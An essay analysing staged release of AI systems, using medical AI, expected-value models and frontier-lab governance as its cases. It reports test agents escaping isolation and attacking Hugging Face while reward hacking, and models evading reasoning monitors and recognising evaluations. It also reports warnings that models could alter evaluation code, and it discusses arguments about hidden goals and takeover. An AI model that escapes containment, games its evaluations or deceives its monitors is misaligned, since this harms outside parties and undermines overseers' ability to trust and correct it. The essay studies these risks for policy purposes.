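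In September 2026 Altman pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed the first agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators can examine unreleased models, training data and source code as each assessment requires. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms for Apollo, which will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to study whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish anything it learns only from talking to employees, though it may disclose that OpenAI refused.

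These terms fall short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the programme "much more restrictive" than employee-level access. The programme is a real improvement on a company's unsupported word, because an assessor who finds a serious problem can make it public. But OpenAI still decides whether to release a model.

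### Health advice without clinical stages

In January 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT where people can connect their medical records and fitness apps and ask questions about them. OpenAI said that more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health, and that more than 260 doctors had helped develop the feature. A small group of users got it first, and OpenAI planned to extend it within weeks to users everywhere except most of Europe. In a few weeks OpenAI could find out whether the software reads records correctly, but it could learn very little about whether people delay treatment they need.

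OpenAI says the feature is meant to support medical care, not to diagnose or treat. Under US law, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on its maker's intended use, so a general product described this way can answer a patient's question without going through the four clinical phases that hospitals have borrowed from drug trials. Utah required doctors to check every early renewal that Doctronic's software recommended, even for a blood pressure pill, but no doctor has to check ChatGPT's answer when someone asks whether to stop taking one.

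Testing the model alone is a poor substitute for those phases. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of an illness and asked what might be wrong and where they should seek help. Language models given the same descriptions named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted those models named a relevant condition in less than 35% of cases, no better than people who used a search engine or whatever else they normally would. Some of the people consulting the models left important symptoms out of their questions. The models dated from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, but only another comparison with real users would show whether they do.

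In February 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York reported an independent test of ChatGPT Health. It failed to send the patient to an emergency department in about half of the invented cases that doctors considered emergencies. Real users might have described their symptoms differently, and OpenAI has since changed its models. But the results were published after the product had reached the public, whereas a drug's maker would have needed such results before release.

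### Harm before release

Most of the gates described so far stand between a developer and the public. In July 2026, an AI system harmed an outside organisation before reaching any of these gates. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company was testing its models' hacking ability on its own systems, with safeguards reduced to show the full extent of that ability. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to target it.

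METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. This is the same reward hacking seen in earlier experiments, but here the agents attacked a real company's systems. Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 30 July. According to Anadolu Agency, three Anthropic models had broken into three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

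OpenAI's retrospective testing suggests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If so, the model put outsiders in more danger during testing than it would have after public release. Unlike volunteers in a phase 1 drug trial, Hugging Face had not agreed to take a risk. To measure how dangerous a model is, developers have to remove some of the protections that would hide its abilities, so they need especially strong isolation during these tests.

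The framework's strictest rule did not apply, because OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical and Astra was not involved in the attack. OpenAI concluded in August that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework and covered all of training.

OpenAI had another failure on 20 September, when a configuration error gave a model in training limited access to the internet. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company stopped training its most capable models until 1 October. It also reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents since it began reviewing their behaviour in July. California has sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

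Staged release therefore has to begin with training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each transition. During research, OpenAI's most advanced models train without live internet access. During internal deployment, employees use a model for practical work, and it is monitored whenever it can use tools. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that models at this stage can have access to the internet and to the company's messages and code, so the risk rises again before any customer is involved. It adds that OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

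OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. When the monitors flag a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitored software works much faster than this, although 30 minutes is quick by the standards of medicine.

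The new stages, like the old ones, have the weakness of relying partly on reading a model's reasoning. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this monitoring. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to have other models play a significant role in supervising its training. In its documentation for GPT-6.2, OpenAI warns that a model could alter evaluation code or results, and that later safety decisions might then rest on false evidence. In October, the research groups METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. This is a good reason to have outsiders examine the early stages too.

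A gate before training is harder to design than a gate before release, because there is no finished model to test. The developer must choose how to isolate the model based on what it might become able to do, then test it repeatedly as it improves. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document their safety measures before continuing any such training run. The same reasoning applies to research on disease. A company that uses hundreds of agents to find drug targets, much as Anthropic used them to search for enzymes, has already deployed those agents and needs a gate at that stage, years before the first patient takes a drug.

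## The argument for incremental deployment, premise by premise

Every month that a useful medical system spends in testing is a month in which it could have helped patients. Anyone who recommends releasing AI in stages therefore has to show that the delay is worth it. The argument has five premises:

1. Serious flaws in a system's objective are likely enough to matter.
2. Small stages reveal those flaws.
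3. The harm done at a small stage is tolerable and reversible.
4. Waiting costs less than the harm it avoids.
5. The people in charge obey the gates.

Some critics think too many people would die because of the delays in incremental deployment. Others think small stages cannot reveal the most dangerous flaws, so even a careful rollout would end badly.

### A simple model

Let *p* be the chance that a system has a serious flaw, *d* the chance that a stage reveals it, and *H* the harm the flaw would do at full scale. Let *B* be the benefit of full release per month and *t* the delay in months. Staging avoids the harm from flaws it reveals and gives up the benefit during the delay, so it is better than immediate release when

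*p* × *d* × *H* > *B* × *t*

The small stage itself produces some benefit and some harm. If it reaches 1% of patients, and benefit and harm both scale with exposure, each side of the inequality shrinks by 1% and the conclusion stays the same.

Suppose a system would save 10,000 lives a month, has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, and would spend six months in a stage that reveals 80% of flaws. The delay would lead to 60,000 deaths that the system could have prevented. If a flaw would kill 1 million people, staging would save 40,000 lives on average, so immediate release would be better. Staging would be better if a flaw would kill 2 million, because it would then save 80,000. The break-even point is a flaw that would kill 1.5 million people, but this figure changes a lot with the assumptions.

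| Assumption changed | Smallest harm that justifies staging |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5 million lives |
| The stage reveals 40% of flaws | 3 million |
| The stage reveals 10% of flaws | 12 million |
| The chance of a flaw is 50% | 150,000 |
| The delay is one month | 250,000 |
| Half the full harm occurs however small the stage | About 3 million |
| All the harm occurs however small the stage | No harm is large enough |

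Under the original assumptions, a six-month delay is justified only if a flaw would do at least as much harm as 150 months of benefit would offset. Many flaws would do less harm than that. For example, if a flawed system killed as many people each month as a sound one would save, and nobody noticed for two years, the harm would equal only 24 months of benefit. The delay is therefore hard to justify for a system with modest risks, unless the chance of a flaw is much higher than 5%.

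### How likely serious flaws are

They are usually more common for new medical treatments, since most drugs that enter human trials prove ineffective or too toxic. If *p* is 50%, six months of staging is worthwhile once the harm would exceed 15 months of benefit.

Patients also lose nothing from a delay if the treatment does not work. *B* should therefore be the benefit people can reasonably expect before the test, which may be much less than the developer promises. If a drug that would save 10,000 lives a month has a one-in-three chance of working, a six-month delay means 20,000 fewer lives saved on average, rather than 60,000. With a 5% chance of a flaw, the break-even harm falls from 1.5 million lives to 500,000.

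Nobody has such a record for AI systems that can run a whole research programme, and estimates of the danger range from negligible to near certain. In AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect its largest effects to take decades and believe that people can stay in control without drastic policies. They would rather make society better at withstanding failures than impose restrictions designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence, which would make things worse if they are right. This is a good argument against a ban but not against gates, since aircraft and medicines are normal technologies that go through gates too.

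In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei objects to treating the risk as a fixed number. He rejects the image of building AI as rolling "grim cosmic dice", arguing that the danger depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their models. If he is right, a delay can lower *p* as well as reveal flaws, provided developers use the time to fix them. Zvi responds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, but does not argue, that careful work can make the risk very small. Careful work has clearly removed some flaws from existing models, but it would do the same for far stronger ones only if developers can find those flaws in time.

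### Flaws that small stages do not reveal

Barnett and Gillen (2024) argue in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* that developers probably could not. They wrote the report at MIRI, but it gives their own views. They use curing cancer as an example of the kind of task they mean.

Their argument starts, like Alexander's, from the fact that nobody can list the steps to a cure, so users have to specify the result. To overcome unforeseen obstacles, the system has to keep choosing actions because they bring the result closer. It also has to learn new facts and skills, so by the end of the project it will differ from the system its developers tested. Finally, training rewards behaviour, and many goals can lead to the same behaviour during training.

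For example, a system whose goal is healthy patients and one whose goal is clear scans will both treat tumours while treatment is the only way to get a clear scan. They will act differently once they can alter the scanner's software. A trial in which neither can alter it would reveal no problem with either system.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the related argument that developers can practise only on systems too weak to overpower humanity, but their methods must then work the first time on one strong enough to do so. The theorems of Marklund and colleagues support this worry. In their model the danger comes from competence, so a weak system's safe behaviour is poor evidence that a strong one will be safe.

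A system might also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. More test cases would not help if it could tell all of them apart from real use. There are signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises evaluations, which makes this possibility harder to dismiss.

This problem doesn't appear in the simple model because the model uses a single detection rate for every flaw. Suppose that 98% of serious flaws are ordinary ones that would each kill 200,000 people, and that a stage catches 90% of them. The other 2% would each kill 100 million, and a stage catches 5% of them. If the overall chance of a flaw is 5%, the stage catches 88% of flaws but avoids only 13% of the expected deaths. Using the average harm and the average detection rate in the formula would give about 97,000 lives saved, but the correct expected number is about 14,000, far fewer than the 60,000 lost to the delay.

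A clean result should therefore reassure people only to the extent that the stage can detect flaws. If a system has a 5% chance of having a flaw, passing a stage that catches 80% of flaws lowers that chance to about 1%, while passing one that catches 10% lowers it only to about 4.5%. The weaker stage can even do harm if officials mistake a pass for proof and give the system more authority than they otherwise would have.

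There are good replies to Barnett and Gillen. Many goals are consistent with a system's training, but that does not show which of them training tends to produce, and a model that has learned from human writing may be more likely to acquire familiar goals than strange ones. Barnett and Gillen also think their report probably contains mistakes, possibly ones that would dramatically change its conclusions. And some dangerous behaviour has appeared early, as when the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 revealed a serious flaw before they were capable of causing a catastrophe.

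In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that incident helped convince him that developers should slow down. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world, and studying them for signs of misalignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI can go wrong.

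This shows that small-scale tests have become more informative, but not that they reveal everything important. The July incident cannot show how many flaws remain hidden, because people can only count those they have found. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulating models case by case is bound to fail because nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers.

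Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) offers a less pessimistic model of imperfect tests. He assumes that a system with a probability *r* of causing a catastrophe fails each safety test with the same probability *r*. A system whose risk stayed at 20% would pass three tests in a row about half the time. Such tests can identify a terrible system but cannot distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In his simulations they are still useful, because people can launch sooner after repeated passes and wait longer after failures. But his assumption fails if a system can recognise a test and hide its intentions, because the most dangerous systems may then be the most likely to pass.

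### Harm that cannot be contained or undone

Giving a faulty acne cream to 100 people instead of 100,000 reduces the harm a thousandfold, and those affected can usually stop using it and recover. But the harm from an AI agent doesn't necessarily depend on how many people use it. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Such agents could do as much harm while being tested by ten employees as they could after release to 10 million customers.

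The table shows that the break-even point doubles to about 3 million lives if half the harm occurs regardless of the stage's size. If all the harm does, the stage reveals the flaw by causing the full disaster, so staging has no advantage over immediate release. Both options may then be unacceptable.

Designers can respond by limiting a system's access instead of its number of users. A research agent might first read published papers on an isolated computer, then propose experiments for people to carry out, and only later order materials or operate laboratory equipment. Each step limits the damage a flaw can cause, but only if the isolation works, and the July attack began with a failure of isolation. Barnett and Gillen also doubt that a system confined tightly enough to be safe could speed up research much. For example, a system that can only read papers would probably be safe, but it could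 not find out whether its drug works.

Reversing a release also becomes harder once people depend on a system. Suppose a health service uses 20 pharmacists to renew prescriptions. After a successful first stage, it gives the work to software and keeps only five pharmacists. If the software later proves dangerous, those five can handle only a quarter of the requests, and patients may be safer with flawed software than with no renewals. The service could avoid this by keeping more pharmacists practiced in the work, but it would lose much of the saving that made the software attractive.

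Customers can also become attached to a product. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days after many of them complained. OpenAI had not removed the model for safety reasons, and it might have resisted the complaints if it had. But the episode shows how quickly people come to rely on a system. Hospitals that could not turn off their sepsis alarms to run a comparison had a more serious version of the same problem. A gate between the first and second stages is therefore easier to obey than one that comes after millions of people have reorganised their work around the system.

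### What waiting costs

Around 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom argues that superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths, and he compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live, and that superintelligent medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

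(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

This figure comes mostly from the 1,400 years. If AI raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%. The formula also compares launching now with never launching, although people could launch later, after making the system safer.

Bostrom therefore asks how long they should wait. In his models, if the risk starts low, it is usually best to launch at once or after a short delay. If the risk is higher and safety research is making progress, it is often best to wait for months or a few years. The best delay is shorter when progress is very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. If the initial risk is extremely high and safety research makes no progress, it is best never to launch.

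He expects the most valuable safety work to begin once researchers have the actual system to study. Progress would be fastest in the first weeks or months, then remain fairly fast for perhaps another year. He therefore favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His argument supports a gate just before deployment, even though he considers delay very harmful.

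Putting his death toll into the simple model gives a similar result. If a system could end all deaths on release, each month of delay would mean about 5.2 million more deaths, and six months would mean 31 million. With a 5% chance of a flaw and an 80% chance of detecting it through staging, a six-month delay would still save lives overall if the flaw would kill more than about 775 million people. If it would kill all 8 billion, a delay of up to five years would be worthwhile.

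The true death toll of delay would be much lower, because no system could end all deaths on its first day. Manufacturers would have to produce treatments and doctors would have to distribute them. Bostrom himself notes that medical advances from AI slightly weaker than superintelligence would need long clinical trials and take time to reach the whole world. The dispute over whether intelligence is the bottleneck in medicine is partly about how much superintelligence could shorten this process.

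Javorsky attacks the same assumption in an interview published by the Center for Humane Technology. She is responding to the "invisible graveyard", the idea that everyone who dies waiting for a cure is a victim of caution. She argues that the race to superintelligence may itself delay cures by taking money from medicine. She puts spending on that race at more than $540 billion in 2026, compared with $7.2 billion for the US National Cancer Institute. The comparison doesn't show that the money spent on the race would otherwise have gone to cancer research, since much of it comes from companies that expect to sell general computing services.

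The argument also depends on a moral judgement about whose lives to count. Bostrom's calculation includes only people alive today, of whom the old and the sick have most to gain from an early launch. A 90-year-old may reasonably accept a gamble that a parent would refuse on behalf of a child. If future generations count too, extinction is far worse than 8 billion deaths, and Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could then be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that any overall judgement would also have to consider other factors. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nevertheless describes the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

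Waiting can harm even the people who support it. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Medicine already reduces this harm by letting some patients with no other options take unapproved drugs outside a trial. A staged release of an AI-designed treatment could do the same, because a dying patient with no alternative has less to lose from an undiscovered flaw. But this works only when the risk falls on the patient who accepts it, and the risk from a misaligned research agent would fall on everyone.

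### Whether the people in charge obey the gates

A stage can reveal a flaw without preventing any harm if nobody acts on the result. Let *g* be the chance that the people in charge do act. Staging is then better when

*p* × *d* × *g* × *H* > *B* × *t*

In the original example with 2 million lives at stake, *g* must be higher than 75%.

A company's incentives may keep it well below that. It loses revenue during a delay, while other people bear most of the harm from a flaw. If it bore the full cost of waiting but only a tenth of the harm, staging would be worthwhile for it only if the harm were ten times the break-even level. Personal fear of a disaster is also a weak safeguard. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a larger one. Better safety techniques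 may then fail to reduce the overall danger, because they encourage such people to launch sooner.

Companies also write many of their own gates. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, acknowledged that their early commitments were often vague and poorly justified. He defended them as first drafts, since mature methods could take decades to develop, and suggested judging companies by how often they revised the commitments and whether they resolved the open questions. This was a sensible way to start, but revision can also loosen a rule. In 2026, Anthropic, which Karnofsky had since joined, dropped its pledge to pause.

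Companies do sometimes delay training or withhold releases. OpenAI abandoned its planned release of GPT-6.1, and on 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic also put new frontier releases on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. Google, meanwhile, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead, so a company acting alone can make few such delays before it loses its lead.

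Another source of pressure, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, is that the companies calling for a slower pace are also raising money to grow. Anthropic has confidentially filed draft papers for a share offering, and Musk's xAI has raised $20 billion. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI would judge Anthropic by its lobbying instead of its essays. He says the company has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models.

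Amodei believes that competition can also raise standards. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This "race to the top" may spread good practices that cost little money. A rival is less likely to give up months of revenue because of it, and Amodei now asks for legislation.

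Under the law he proposes, companies would have to assess their models' risks and accept independent tests, and the government could block models that failed. He also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop its successor. Anthropic already voluntarily waits 14 days, with an exception for safety work. Andrew Yoon of the safety non-profit CivAI thinks even the proposed period would be too short.

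If a law set the rules, someone would still have to make sure the regulator followed them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes for pages about controlling AI but never discusses controlling the officials who could switch it off. He also expects large companies to write rules that keep smaller ones out. Westover and Sheffield fear the opposite, that a weak regulator will let dangerous work continue with a "stamp of approval". Both objections are reasons to set the pass mark in advance and publish the test results, so that outsiders can see when an official ignores a failure or invents one.

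### Where the rival conclusions part

People reach four main conclusions, depending on which premises they accept. One is to release useful systems as soon as possible. Another is to release them in stages but let research continue at full speed. Musk's response to Amodei was close to this second position. He thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

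Amodei would slow the research too. In his September essay, he proposes giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, then coordinating limits on progress among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments. He hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for work including alignment, testing and research into how models work internally. He still calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable".

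The last group would prohibit superintelligence for now. Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* gives the text of an October 2025 statement that would ban its development until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, signed within days, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. The institute supports using AI tools to solve pressing problems, so its position is compatible with narrow medical systems. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would go further, banning superintelligence permanently and pausing other advanced AI development until federal rules were in place.

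| Conclusions compared | Premise in dispute | What they disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Release fast or stage | Waiting costs less than the harm it avoids | Whether months of lost benefit outweigh the flaws a stage would catch |
| Release fast or slow the frontier | Waiting costs less than the harm it avoids | Whether a year or two of safety work would save more people than the delay would cost |
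| Release fast or prohibit | Serious flaws are likely enough to matter | Whether catastrophe is a risk worth taking or close to certain |
| Stage or slow the frontier | The people in charge obey the gates | Whether a company will stop at a gate while its rivals carry on |
| Stage or prohibit | Harm at a small stage is tolerable and reversible | Whether anyone could correct the first serious failure |
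| Slow the frontier or prohibit | Small stages reveal the flaws | Whether studying today's models can make much stronger ones safe |

People who want to release AI quickly and people who want to prohibit it disagree partly about the odds of disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares regard disaster as almost certain, and under Bostrom's own formula, people should not launch if the risk is above 97%. But many people would support a ban at a risk of 10%. They disagree with Bostrom about how much harm waiting does, and especially about whether future generations count.

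Even a small reduction in risk would justify two extra years of safety work. In the extreme case where the work delayed the end of all death by two years, about 124 million more people would die. If the danger is the death of all 8 billion people, lowering the risk by 1.6 percentage points would save more lives than that on average. Amodei expects a much larger reduction. However, the calculation assumes that the slowdown happens everywhere. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the proposed slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold China back. If cautious companies slowed down and reckless ones overtook them, the risk could rise.

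The choice between staging and prohibition depends on how much harm could come from flaws that the gates miss. If a system has a 5% chance of a flaw and the gates have an 80% chance of detecting it, the chance of an undetected flaw is 1%. If that flaw would kill 2 million people, the expected loss is 20,000 lives, and the system in the original example would save that many in two months. If it would kill everyone, the expected loss is 80 million lives, and the same system would need more than 650 years to save that many.

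A ban on superintelligence gives up only the benefits that narrower systems cannot provide. If narrow medical tools could save 8,000 of the 10,000 lives a month, the ban would give up the other 2,000. If they could save only 1,000, it would give up 9,000. Barnett and Gillen accept that AI can be both safe and useful on simpler tasks, but they think these systems could not speed up research dramatically. Javorsky expects much more from specialised tools, such as models that predict whether a drug is toxic. The journalist Kelsey Piper doubts that general models have a large advantage here. In *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, Demsas (2026) describes Piper's view that language models are good at tasks with checkable answers, but that curing cancer involves many tasks whose answers nobody can check.
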